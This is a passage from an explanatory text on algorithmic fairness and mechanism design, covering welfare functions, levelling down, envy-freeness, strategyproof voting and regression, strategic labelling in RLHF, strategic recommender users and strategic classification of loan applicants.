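Someone who looks only at inequality must prefer model 1 to model 4, because model 1 treats everyone the same. Yet four of the five people do better under model 4, and the fifth loses only 0.02. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The square-root score avoids the problem because it ranks model 4 above model 1. When two models have the same total, it also ranks the more equal one higher, because an extra unit raises the square root of a small number more than that of a large one.

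The square root is one of a family of scores that add up b^α across people, where b is a person's benefit and the designer chooses α. With α = 1, the score is the ordinary sum. Lower values of α give more weight to people with little benefit. At α = 0, a logarithm replaces the power, and the ranking is the same as with the Nash product. For negative α, the powers are subtracted instead of added, and as α falls toward minus infinity, the ranking approaches the worst-off rule.

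There is a good reason to focus on this family. Economists have proved that a continuous welfare function must belong to it if it meets four conditions:

- The score rises when everyone is better off.
- It does not depend on who gets which benefit.
- People whose benefits stay the same do not affect the comparison between two policies.
- Multiplying all the benefits by the same number does not change the ranking.

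Anyone who accepts these conditions has only α left to choose, but the veil does not determine it. The economist John Harsanyi, who had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, concluded that people behind the veil would maximise average utility. Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off. Under a strict worst-off rule, model 1 beats model 4 because 0.8 is more than 0.78. The power score ranks them the same way only when α is below about −64, which is extremely cautious.

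*Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) offers an objective that may be easier to explain to the public. The designer chooses a share, α, and maximises average welfare among the worst-affected α of people. For the worst-affected 20%, model 1 is better. For the worst-affected 40%, model 4 is better, with an average of 0.84 against 0.8. The designer can also evaluate an existing policy at several values of α to see who would gain from a change.

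Heidari and colleagues put their test into practice by training a model to make as few errors as possible while keeping the average welfare score above a minimum. They used data on American criminal defendants whom a tool called COMPAS had scored for risk of reoffending. They gave a defendant a benefit of 1 for a correct prediction, 0 for an undeservedly bad one and 1.5 for an undeservedly good one. As they raised the minimum, inequality between individuals and the gaps in error rates between racial groups fell, but so did accuracy.

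Part of this improvement arises because a model can always raise defendants' welfare by giving more of them good predictions. The gap in undeservedly bad predictions reached zero only when nobody got one. The score also leaves out the people whom a released defendant might harm. Heidari and colleagues say they intend to measure how desirable decisions are for the people judged, not for society. A designer who wants to use the method for a real decision therefore needs to account for other people's interests or limit the number of favourable decisions.

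### When parity makes everyone worse off

Levelling down can also happen when a developer adds a parity constraint. If policy C in the city's grant example were replaced with a policy D that gives each group 3, a city that insisted on equal utilities would have to choose D. Both groups would do better under B, which gives them 7 and 4. B also has a higher product and a higher minimum than D, and a higher weighted sum for any positive weights.

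Hu and Chen show that this can happen in machine learning. They use a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the people it accepts and those it refuses. They limit how strongly group membership may be associated with being far over on the favourable side of the boundary. A number, ε, sets this limit, and a smaller ε makes it stricter. They measure a group's welfare by the share of its members that the model accepts.

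Lowering ε tightens the constraint, which moves the boundary and raises the learner's loss. For a while, nobody's decision may change, so the model meets a stricter standard without helping anyone. When someone does cross the boundary, the group that the constraint should help may gain an acceptance, or the model may reject someone it previously accepted, with nobody gaining in return. Hu and Chen prove that always preferring the stricter constraint violates the Pareto principle, because it sometimes means choosing a result that is worse for both groups and for the learner.

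They also tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of American census records, treating women and men as the two groups. The constraint began to affect the model when ε fell below about 0.175. As they tightened it, each group's welfare went up and down, and some of the stricter models were worse for both groups than looser ones.

The theorem proves that such harm is possible, but not that it is typical. Hu and Chen's welfare measure also counts every acceptance as a gain, although borrowers may end up worse off if they cannot repay a loan. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues go further and argue that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups.

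*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) proposes equalising welfare instead of acceptance or error rates. This takes account of how much a decision matters to people, but it does not prevent levelling down, since policy D gives both groups the same welfare. A simpler safeguard is to train the model at several levels of strictness and discard any version that is worse for every group than another version. The developer can then use a welfare function to choose among the rest.

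### The case for parity as a right

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that policymakers should judge policies only by their effect on people's well-being, because pursuing fairness for its own sake can leave everyone worse off. Many people disagree because they see equal treatment as a right. If a bank refuses a woman a loan because of her sex, she has a complaint even if the bank's policy raises total welfare. In 2011 the European Court of Justice took a similar view of insurance, ruling that insurers could no longer set different premiums for men and women, although the sexes differ in average risk.

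Another argument for parity is that it is easier to audit. An auditor can check acceptance rates from a firm's records, whereas a welfare calculation depends on utility estimates that the firm can adjust to get the answer it wants.

But a right to be judged by the same rules differs from a right to equal acceptance rates, and the two can conflict. The lender with perfect foresight in the earlier example could equalise its acceptance rates only by holding the two groups to different standards. The argument from rights is also weak for policy D, since it is hard to see whom the right would protect when both groups would rather have B. Hu and Chen accept that a sum of utilities does not capture every reason to limit inequality. A designer can respect both rights and welfare by ruling out policies that violate people's rights, then choosing the remaining policy with the highest welfare.

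### Fairness based on what people want

Parity constraints and most of the welfare calculations above assume that everyone wants the same thing. That is reasonable for loans but not for job adverts, where one person may want night shifts and another may want to avoid them. Economists who study how to divide goods have a test for such cases. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's outcome to their own:

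uᵢ(i's outcome) ≥ uᵢ(j's outcome) for every pair of people i and j

Both sides of the envy-freeness test use the same person's utility, so it does not require comparing utilities between people. Unlike justified envy in school choice, it also ignores priorities. As *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) points out, envy-freeness depends only on preferences, not on people's traits or qualifications.

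Balcan and Noothigattu (2018), in *Envy-Free Classification*, propose envy-freeness as a fairness test for classifiers. Giving Alice a credit card with a lower annual fee than Bob's is not unfair by their standard if Bob prefers his own card for its rewards. Balcan and Noothigattu doubt that anyone can produce a credible version of the similarity measure that individual fairness needs, and they think preferences are easier to learn, for example from the adverts people click on.

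Giving everyone their favourite outcome is envy-free, but it may cause the decision-maker a large loss. A lottery can reduce that loss. Suppose a platform wants to show Gita advert P and Hugo advert R, and loses 1 whenever it shows either of them anything else. Gita values P at 0, Q at 1 and R at 0.1, while Hugo values only R. If the platform shows the adverts it prefers, Gita envies Hugo. If it must choose one fixed advert for each person, it loses at least 1 by removing the envy. But it can show Gita advert Q one time in ten and P the rest of the time. Her average utility is then 0.1, the same as she would get from Hugo's advert, so she no longer envies him, and the platform's average loss is 0.1.

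Gita still gets a useless advert nine times out of ten. Envy-freeness allows this because it only requires that she does not want to swap with Hugo.

A classifier must also work for people who were not in the training data. Balcan and Noothigattu therefore ask how large a sample must be for a classifier that is envy-free on the sample to be nearly envy-free for everyone. If developers can use any classifier at all, the required sample grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features, even more than half a million people are not enough in the worst case. Choosing from a simpler family of classifiers makes the method more practical, because the required sample then grows almost in proportion to the family's complexity.

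Envy-freeness fails when everyone wants the same outcome. If all applicants want a loan, an envy-free lender must give each of them the same chance of getting one, however likely they are to repay. Balcan and Noothigattu agree that this is unreasonable, and recommend envy-freeness for decisions with many possible outcomes, such as advertising.

### Combining preferences with qualifications

In *Preference-Informed Fairness*, Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) look for a definition of fairness that respects people's preferences without ignoring their qualifications. They imagine a careers fair where three equally qualified students can each have one interview, and each prefers a different employer. Individual fairness requires the university to give similar students similar chances of each interview, so it forbids the obvious solution of giving each student their first choice.

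If a fourth student with much lower grades also wants to see X but gets no interview, she will envy the student who sees X. The result is then not envy-free, though many people would call it fair.

Kim and colleagues start from individual fairness but allow exceptions that people like. For each pair of students, the first must like her outcome at least as much as some outcome that would be similar enough to the second's, given how alike the two students are. The three qualified students' interviews meet this rule because each student prefers her own interview to the others'. The fourth student's lack of an interview is also acceptable, because her grades are so different from theirs that the rule does not require her to get a similar outcome.

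Allowing such exceptions can greatly increase total utility. Suppose 100 equally qualified people choose between ten employers, and each employer is the favourite of ten people. If a person's utility is 1 for their favourite and 0 for any other, giving everyone their favourite yields a total of 100. Individual fairness requires the same lottery for everyone, and any such lottery yields an average total of 10. Kim and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two totals can be as large as the number of outcomes, or even the number of people if they care about the exact odds in a more complicated way. These are extreme cases, in which everyone is equally qualified and values only one thing.

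Allowing different treatment as long as nobody envies anyone else can hurt people if the decision-maker does not share their interests. Suppose a platform earns 60 cents for showing a useful job advert to anyone. It earns a dollar for showing men one worthless advert and women another, but nothing for showing either advert to the other group. If it must treat everyone alike, it shows the job advert, since either of the others would earn an average of only 50 cents. If it needs only to avoid envy, it shows the worthless adverts, which cause no envy because neither is useful to anyone. Kim and colleagues suggest requiring total welfare, or even each person's utility, to be at least as high as under an individually fair policy.

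The choice between parity and preference-based definitions of fairness depends partly on where the preferences come from. Showing men and women job adverts at the same rate does little good if the women's adverts are for jobs they do not want, and a preference-based test can detect this. But a woman who has seldom seen adverts for engineering jobs may show little interest in them, so a platform that learns from her clicks can stop showing them to her without causing envy. A parity check would reveal the resulting gap between men and women in who sees engineering adverts.

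Parity can also reveal when small grievances are concentrated in one group. Developers usually use approximate envy-freeness, which allows a little envy. Finocchiaro and colleagues note in their survey that such relaxed standards can miss differences between groups. A system could pass even if every woman slightly preferred a man's outcome to her own.

### Who sets the weights

In practice, a ministry, a company or an engineer chooses the welfare weights, rather than the social planner economists often imagine. Finocchiaro and colleagues note that welfare economists rarely explain where the weights should come from. Hu and Chen point to research that derives them from theories of justice, from surveys and experiments, and from existing policies. Government economists already use some of these methods. British Treasury guidance from 2022, for example, uses an estimate of how the value of money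 falls as income rises. The estimate implies that a pound is worth about two and a half times as much to someone on half the median income as to someone on the median.

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, think that debates about algorithms pay too little attention to who gets to make such choices. They first criticise the usual definitions of fairness on three grounds:

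- **Merit.** The definitions accept inequality between people whom the decision-maker considers to have different merit. The lender with perfect foresight passes a test of equal error rates, whatever caused the difference between the groups in their ability to repay.
- **Narrow scope.** They consider only how the algorithm treats people, and leave out its effect on inequality in the wider world.
- **Groups only.** They ignore inequality within groups. If a policy gives 10 to the rich member of each group and nothing to the poor one, the group averages are the same as if everyone got 5.

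A welfare function can address all of these problems if it covers the right people and outcomes. In the last example, the Nash product over the four individuals is 0 for the unequal policy and 625 for the equal one. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) takes this approach by assuming that the decision-maker's own aim is to reduce inequality or raise welfare.

Abebe and Kasy (2021), in *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, ask who has the power to choose an algorithm's objective. A formula labelled "social welfare" can make one company's priorities look like everyone's. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, similarly argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have little clear connection with what happens to people, and that critics should examine the organisations and politics around it. Stating the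 formula's weights openly does not answer these objections, because the people affected may still have no say in choosing them. But it does give them something definite to dispute, which they do not have when the weights are hidden in a measure of accuracy.

Outsiders can also work out the weights that an existing policy implies. If the city chooses policy C over A and B, its weighted sum gives the second group at least twice the weight of the first, even if its officials say otherwise. Hu and Chen prove more generally that some set of welfare weights can justify any classifier's decisions. The more a person would gain from a favourable decision, the smaller the weight needed to justify it.

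Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, turn this idea into a method for auditing real policies. They use machine learning to estimate how much each household benefits from a programme, then look for the welfare weights and the weights on different outcomes that best explain who got priority. The method builds on earlier work that recovered welfare weights from tax schedules (VoxDev).

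Björkegren and colleagues applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families who sent their children to school and to health check-ups. The programme gave priority to indigenous households, and they found that these households also benefited more from it. After accounting for this, they found that the programme's implied welfare weight was lower for indigenous households than for others, although the priority alone might suggest that its designers cared more about them.

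A household can be ahead in the queue for a grant and still have a lower implied welfare weight than a household behind it. Suppose one household would gain 10 from the grant and another would gain 5. If both have the same welfare weight, the first should have twice the priority. If it has only 1.5 times the priority, its implied weight is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 of the other's.

The recovered weights describe the policy, not necessarily the intentions behind it. Officials who did not know that indigenous households would benefit more could have produced the same result while valuing everyone equally. The weights also depend on which benefits the researchers measure and how well. PROGRESA was unusually easy to study because the government introduced it in randomly chosen villages first, which let researchers compare them with villages still waiting. To audit a commercial lender in the same way, outsiders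 would need to know who applied, who got a loan and what difference the loan made, and much of that information belongs to the lender.

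## Getting truthful information from users

A welfare function combines people's gains and losses. Often only the people themselves know these, so many systems ask them. Recommenders collect ratings, public bodies survey residents, and AI companies ask people which of two chatbot answers is better. If the replies affect what people get, some will have a reason to give false ones. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) distinguishes this problem from that of people changing the features a system judges them on, which needs different remedies.

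### The mean and the median

Suppose Ines, Jonas and Kemal share an AI assistant at work, and the company asks them how many sentences the assistant's answers should have. Ines wants 2, Jonas wants 4 and Kemal wants 9. Each is happier the closer the result is to their own number.

If the company takes the mean, the answers will have (2 + 4 + 9) ÷ 3 = 5 sentences. Kemal can do better by asking for 15, which raises the mean to 7. Ines and Jonas can respond by asking for less than they want. If the company accepts any number from 0 to 20, then in equilibrium Ines and Jonas both say 0, Kemal says 20, and the mean is 6.67.

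If the company takes the median, or middle number, the result is 4. Kemal wants a higher result, but 4 is still the middle number if he says 15. Saying less than 4 would only lower it. Ines wants 2 but can only push the result further away from it, and Jonas already has what he wants. The same reasoning works whatever the others say, so the median is strategyproof.

| Rule and behaviour | Result | Squared errors for Ines, Jonas and Kemal | Total |
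|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all honest | 5 | 9 + 1 + 16 | 26 |
| Median, all honest | 4 | 4 + 0 + 25 | 29 |
| Mean, all strategic | 6.67 | 21.8 + 7.1 + 5.4 | 34.3 |

The mean of the true values has the lowest possible total squared error, so using the median to get truthful reports adds 3 to the total. But the company gets the mean's total of 26 only if everyone is honest. Once all three people act strategically, the mean does worse than the median. The comparison also depends on how the company measures errors. If it adds up distances instead of squared distances, the median is better even when everyone is honest, with a total of 7 against 8.

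### When a truthful rule exists

The median works here because the three people have single-peaked preferences: each has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it on either side. Hervé Moulin studied strategyproof rules for such preferences in 1980. Without single peaks, the median can give someone a reason to lie. Suppose Kemal would rather have 2 sentences than 4, because he finds four too long to skim and too short to be useful. He could then say 0 to make 2 the middle number.

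Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this difficulty is general. If people can rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule that does not use chance is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite.

Voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Suppose seven employees choose among assistants X, Y and Z with one vote each. Three rank them X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, X, Z, and two rank them Z, Y, X. If everyone votes honestly, X wins with three votes. If Z's two supporters vote for Y instead, Y wins with four votes, which they prefer to X winning.

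The theorem does not apply if preferences have a restricted form, such as being single-peaked, or if only two options are possible. Randomization and payments also help.

### Payments for truthful reports

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the option with the highest total reported value, then charges each person for the loss their presence causes the others. In a second-price auction for a painting, for example, the winner keeps the next-highest bidder from getting the painting and pays the amount that bidder offered.

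Suppose Ines would gain 6 from assistant X, while Jonas and Kemal would gain 3 and 2 from assistant Y. X wins by 6 to 5. Without Ines, Jonas and Kemal would have had Y, so she pays the 5 that they lose and still gains 1. Jonas and Kemal do not change the result, so they pay nothing.

Now suppose Jonas claims that Y is worth 5 to him. Y wins by 7 to 6, but Jonas must pay what the others lose because of his claim. Without him, Ines and Kemal would have had X, which is worth 6 to them in total. They get Y instead, which is worth 2 to them, so Jonas pays 4. Y is really worth only 3 to him, so lying leaves him 1 worse off.

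VCG is vulnerable to collusion. If Jonas and Kemal both claim that Y is worth 100, Y wins and neither pays anything, because Y would still have won if either one of them had been absent. The mechanism also requires people to value outcomes in money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts VCG to systems that learn from people's comparisons between options.

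In other cases the operator wants to pay people for honest opinions that it cannot check. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two older methods for this. Under output agreement, two people earn money when their answers match, but they can also earn it by always giving the same answer. Under the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives an opinion and guesses how many others share it. The operator pays more for opinions that prove more common than people guessed. People who like a film tend to expect more fans than other people do, so they expect their honest answer to be more common than the group guesses.

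### Strategyproof regression

Most learning systems fit a rule to many reports instead of choosing one number. For example, the company might let the length of an answer depend on the difficulty of the question:

Length = a + b × difficulty

Each employee asks questions of a known difficulty and reports the length that suits them. The standard method, least squares, chooses a and b to minimise the total squared error. It has the same flaw as the mean, because without the difficulty term it gives the mean.

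Ofer Dekel, Felix Fischer and Ariel Procaccia showed in 2010 that minimising the total absolute error can remove the reason to lie when each person cares about a single prediction. This method extends the median, so an employee who already wants longer answers than the rule gives cannot lengthen them by asking for still longer ones. Several rules may fit equally well, so the designer also needs a way to break ties. Chen, Podimata and colleagues prove in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) that choosing the tied rule with the smallest coefficients also prevents groups from gaining by lying together.

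The guarantee can fail when one person supplies several labels. Suppose Lena's honest ratings of three items are 3, 3 and 9, and Marco rates two other items both 9. The system must use one number for all five items, and the median is 9. If Lena changes her 9 to a 3, the median falls to 3, which fits her honest ratings better.

Dekel and colleagues address this by replacing each person's ratings with the single number that fits that person best, then taking the median. Lena's ratings become 3, 3 and 3, so she no longer needs to lie. The median is then 3, which gives a total absolute error of 18, while 9 would have given 12. They proved that for simple rules like this one, the error is never more than three times the minimum. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (2024) considers a designer who also has outside advice about the best rule.

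In *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) study the case where each person reports one label. For a rule with d adjustable numbers, they give a strategyproof method whose squared error is at most d + 1 times that of least squares on honest data. They also prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee a lower ratio, which settles a question that Chen and colleagues left open.

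With one adjustable number, the limit is 2. The median comes close to this limit if 51 people want 0 and 49 want 10, with a squared error of 4,900 against 2,499 for the mean. In the example with Ines, Jonas and Kemal, the ratio was only 29 ÷ 26, or about 1.12.

With ten adjustable numbers, the limit is 11. Chance can reduce this a great deal if the designer accepts a method in which honesty is best on average, though not for every outcome of the lottery. If people care about the plain distance between the prediction and their true label, the limit becomes

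2 − 1 ÷ (d/2 rounded up + 1)

For d = 10 this is about 1.83. If people care about the squared distance, it remains 11.

### Feedback that trains language models

Developers of chatbots use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People known as labellers compare pairs of answers and say which is better. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to these choices, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the choices is

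Chance of choosing A over B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is an answer's score for that labeller. If the scores are equal the chance is 50%, and if A scores one point more it is 73%.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how one labeller can skew the result. In a version of its example, there are two labellers: Nadia, who cares only about detail, and Omar, who cares only about politeness. The developer estimates what each values and chooses the answer with the highest total estimated value to both.

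| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Honest total | Total after Nadia lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, A wins and Nadia gets 0.5. But she can pretend to dislike politeness as much as she likes detail by favouring ruder answers in her comparisons. Her reported score for A is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so B wins. Nadia gets 0.75, Omar gets nothing, and their true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

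In the worst case, a single labeller can destroy nearly all the welfare. This can happen if the labeller's preferred answer has a feature nobody cares about, such as an unusual layout. The labeller can then outweigh everyone else by pretending to care intensely about the layout.

Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In a Borda count, each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it, so a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), reward learning can implicitly combine labellers' preferences as a Borda count does, which gives labellers a reason to misreport them.

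#### What truthfulness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite answer, which they value at 1, and value the others' favourites at 0. They all value the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total, but a dictator would choose their own favourite, which is worth only 1 in total, and so would a labeller drawn at random. When chance is allowed, the only other strategyproof rules choose between two fixed answers or mix such rules with dictatorships, and they can also fail to choose the compromise.

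To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the chatbot can adjust each feature of its answers independently. They also avoid payments, which they consider impractical in many settings. Their method has three steps:

- Estimate how much each labeller values each feature, with a margin of error.
- Take the median value for each feature.
- Choose the chatbot behaviour that does best under the least favourable values within the margins.

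If the estimates were perfect, labellers would do best to answer honestly, because those who like a feature could not raise its median by exaggerating. With real data, a labeller can gain a little by exploiting errors in the estimates. The possible gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. A hundred times as many comparisons would reduce it to about a tenth.

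The loss of welfare is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the developer doubles the number of labellers, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

The first term also relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of labellers grows. This is reasonable only if opinions are spread evenly around the average. Suppose 60% of labellers value a feature at −1 and 40% value it at 4. The mean is 1 and the median is −1, however many labellers there are, so the method would suppress the feature even though it raises total welfare.

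#### Voting on each question

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to a choice between two answers. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues rely on this exception in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). They assume that each question has two possible answers and that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features. The developer estimates those preferences, then holds a separate vote on each question that counts only which answer people prefer, not how strongly. They prove that this method is strategyproof.

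One such rule is random dictatorship, which picks a labeller at random for each question and gives the answer that person prefers. A single model can replace the lottery by giving each answer with a suitable probability, and can match the lottery's average effect exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF resembles this lottery when the questions in training match those in use. Unlike the lottery, RLHF copies labellers' choices, which vary. Someone with a mild preference for A might choose it only 60% of the time, but would have more influence by choosing it every time, and so has an incentive to exaggerate.

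Voting can choose an answer with a lower total gain because it ignores how much people care. Suppose nine people would each gain 1 from answer A, and one person would gain 10 from answer B. B has the higher total, but random dictatorship chooses A nine times in ten and a majority vote always does. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from random dictatorship can be arbitrarily large.

They then calculated the loss for four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Random dictatorship lost a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, and less where majorities were larger. These calculations use preferences inferred from people's choices, so they do not measure whether anyone would lie.

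Random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and the rule with the highest total welfare would each leave some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data worse off than answers chosen at random would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer can set a minimum level of welfare for everyone, although this lowers average welfare somewhat. Such a minimum could also give people a new reason to overstate how much an answer would harm them.

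### How people behave with recommenders

The theory shows what people could gain by misreporting. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adapt their behaviour to an algorithm. They built a music player, recruited 750 people online to use it, and analysed data from 657 of them. The participants listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions.

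The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest got no new information. The songs were random in every case, so differences in recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour.

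Participants who believed likes and dislikes mattered more used those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed listening time mattered more. Promising participants personal recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes, 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song, and 6.9 clicks on other controls.

Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. That could explain why they used the like button more after hearing that it mattered. It is a less convincing explanation for the effect of promising them recommendations, because the researchers had not mentioned skips or the other controls.

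Users who press "like" more often may just be giving the algorithm more information, not being dishonest. The clearest evidence of false signals comes from the follow-up survey. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. Others ignored songs they liked because they did not want too many similar ones.

About 47% of participants described changing their behaviour to influence algorithms in everyday life, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. Cen and colleagues got these rough figures by asking ChatGPT to classify the answers in ten separate sessions. The 47% is an average, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

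Such behaviour can mislead a platform that compares two algorithms by counting likes. Users may press the like button more often under the worse algorithm because they are trying to correct it.

#### Why minorities may hide their tastes

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, show that this can cause harm even when the platform wants exactly what its users want. In their model, the platform first shows everyone a mix of videos and then bases later recommendations on what they watch.

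Suppose majority users like all the videos made for them and 90% of mainstream videos. Minority users like 90% of the videos made for their own group and 90% of mainstream videos. If minority users watch mainstream videos, the platform may mistake them for majority users and recommend videos they do not like. Minority users who care enough about future recommendations therefore do better by skipping all mainstream videos. Haupt and colleagues add that minority users may watch videos associated with their group even when they do not enjoy them. The platform then gets an exaggerated picture of the group's tastes, which can harm other members.

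The model assumes that users understand the recommendation rule perfectly, but real users have to guess. Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and nearly 60% said they took steps to influence their feed. About 30% said they would watch a wider range of videos if the app had a private mode. The sample was small and came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, so it may not represent TikTok's users.

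Haupt and colleagues suggest that platforms could ignore what people watch in some categories and tell them so. Minority users could then enjoy mainstream videos without affecting their later recommendations. But the platform would have less information and might recommend the wrong videos more often. The platform could also give minority tastes extra weight, at some risk to other users, or choose more informative videos for the first stage.

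Strategic ratings can also help other users. A recommender that rarely tries unfamiliar items may learn too little about minority tastes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, majority users can improve recommendations for minority users by deliberately overrating niche items, without making their own recommendations worse. A rule that prevented all strategic rating would also prevent this benefit.

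### Do enough people care to lie?

On a personal feed, each user's own behaviour largely determines what that user sees, and the experiment by Cen and colleagues suggests that many people respond to this. It found effects among participants both under and over 35. These results are evidence against the objection that most people neither know how these systems work nor care enough to manipulate them.

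The objection is stronger when a system pools feedback from many people. If a developer averages 10,000 reports, someone who says 15 instead of 9 moves the result by only 0.0006. A hired labeller may also never use the finished chatbot, and so has little reason to misreport. But a company or campaign that controlled 500 of the reports could move the result by 0.3 if it exaggerated each one by the same amount. Strategic labelling is therefore a more realistic concern when the pool is small or open to organised groups.

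Careless and inconsistent answers may be a more common problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that, among people judging harmful content, the least consistent labellers were also more permissive. Using only the more consistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, which could happen without anyone lying. Developers who collect comparisons from ordinary users instead of hired labellers also have to identify unreliable answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the quality of users' answers and give the better ones more weight.

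Some strategyproof rules also protect against mistakes. If Kemal types 90 instead of 9, the mean rises from 5 to 32, but the median is still 4. A developer may have good reason to use a median even if nobody is likely to lie. The main argument against the median is that it ignores strong preferences, so before adopting it the developer should check whether a minority would lose heavily.

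## Setting a decision rule that people will respond to

Using a median can keep people from gaining by misreporting what they want. It doesn't help a lender, because loan applicants all want to be approved and can change the features the lender judges them on, such as their debts or number of accounts. In strategic classification, the decision-maker anticipates these changes when setting the rule, as the buyer of produce did when she allowed for dye in deciding which crates to accept.

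### A loan cut-off, step by step

In the model that Hardt and colleagues set out, the lender first announces its rule. Applicants then decide whether to change their features, at a cost, and the lender applies the rule to the features it sees. Each applicant maximises

Utility = value of the decision − cost of the change

The lender maximises the share of applicants for whom

decision on the changed features = true quality, given the original features

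This objective treats every change as gaming, since it assumes that nobody becomes a better borrower by changing a feature.

Suppose the lender uses a credit score, and people repay if their original score is at least 600. A loan is worth 3 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 0.1. An applicant will therefore raise their score by up to 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 points, assuming that those who would just break even go ahead. With a cut-off of 600, everyone who starts at 570 or above gets a loan, including many who will not repay.

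A lender that anticipates this sets the cut-off at 630. An applicant who starts at 599 would need 31 more points, which cost 3.1, so she does not try. Everyone who starts at 600 or above can still get a loan, and the lender makes no mistakes.

But applicants who start between 600 and 630 must now pay to show that they are good borrowers. Someone at 610 spends 2 to get a loan worth 3 to her, and someone at 600 gains nothing. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a similar example, in which the cut-off rises from 50 to 52, and notes that the people who pay were qualified, and identifiable as such, before anyone could game the rule. The burden is also unequal if raising a score costs some groups more than others.

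### When the best rule is easy to find

A lender that uses a single score only has to move the cut-off. Most lenders look at many features, and how hard it is to find the best rule then depends on what it takes for applicants to change those features.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for what they call separable costs, where each set of features has a price and moving to a more expensive set costs the difference. For example, going from 50 books at home to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Moving between two sets with the same price costs nothing, so no rule can treat applicants with one set differently from applicants with the other. The lender can therefore sort applicants only by price, and its best rule is a cut-off on that price. To find it, the lender tries each possible cut-off on past cases, works out who would respond, and counts the errors.

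With enough examples, this method gets as close as the lender wants to the best accuracy any rule can achieve against strategic applicants. That accuracy may still be low if the features that predict repayment are easy to change, because applicants who will not repay can then copy those who will.

Hardt and colleagues proved that, for costs in general, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, even if the lender knows every applicant's true quality and the costs behave like ordinary distances. NP-hard means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The problem is hard because a lender that accepts one set of features also accepts everyone who would gain by changing their features to match, so it cannot judge each set separately. With 30 sets of features, there are more than a billion possible rules. However, the proof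 concerns the worst cases and a margin of error that shrinks as the population grows, so a lender may still be able to find a good rule for its own applicants.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They guessed how hard it would be for spammers to change each of 15 features, then simulated spammers for whom the actual difficulty differed from the guesses. Their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when the spammers changed little. The method can therefore work despite some errors in the guesses, but real spammers might not have behaved like the simulated ones.

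Later researchers have asked how much data the decision-maker needs. Podimata describes several of their results:

- Ordinary training that ignores incentives can do badly. Hanrui Zhang and Vincent Conitzer get better results by treating each reported set of features as if it came from the worst applicant who could have produced it.
- If developers can learn a family of rules from honest data, they can also learn it when people manipulate their features. The developers need to know which changes are possible, but a rough idea is enough and adds little to the amount of data required.
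- People may value acceptance differently. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the original model to such cases and measures how much harder they make learning.

Even with enough data, finding the best overall rule can take too much computing time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this problem as intractable in general, and also considers locally optimal rules, which no small change would improve.

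### Retraining instead of planning ahead

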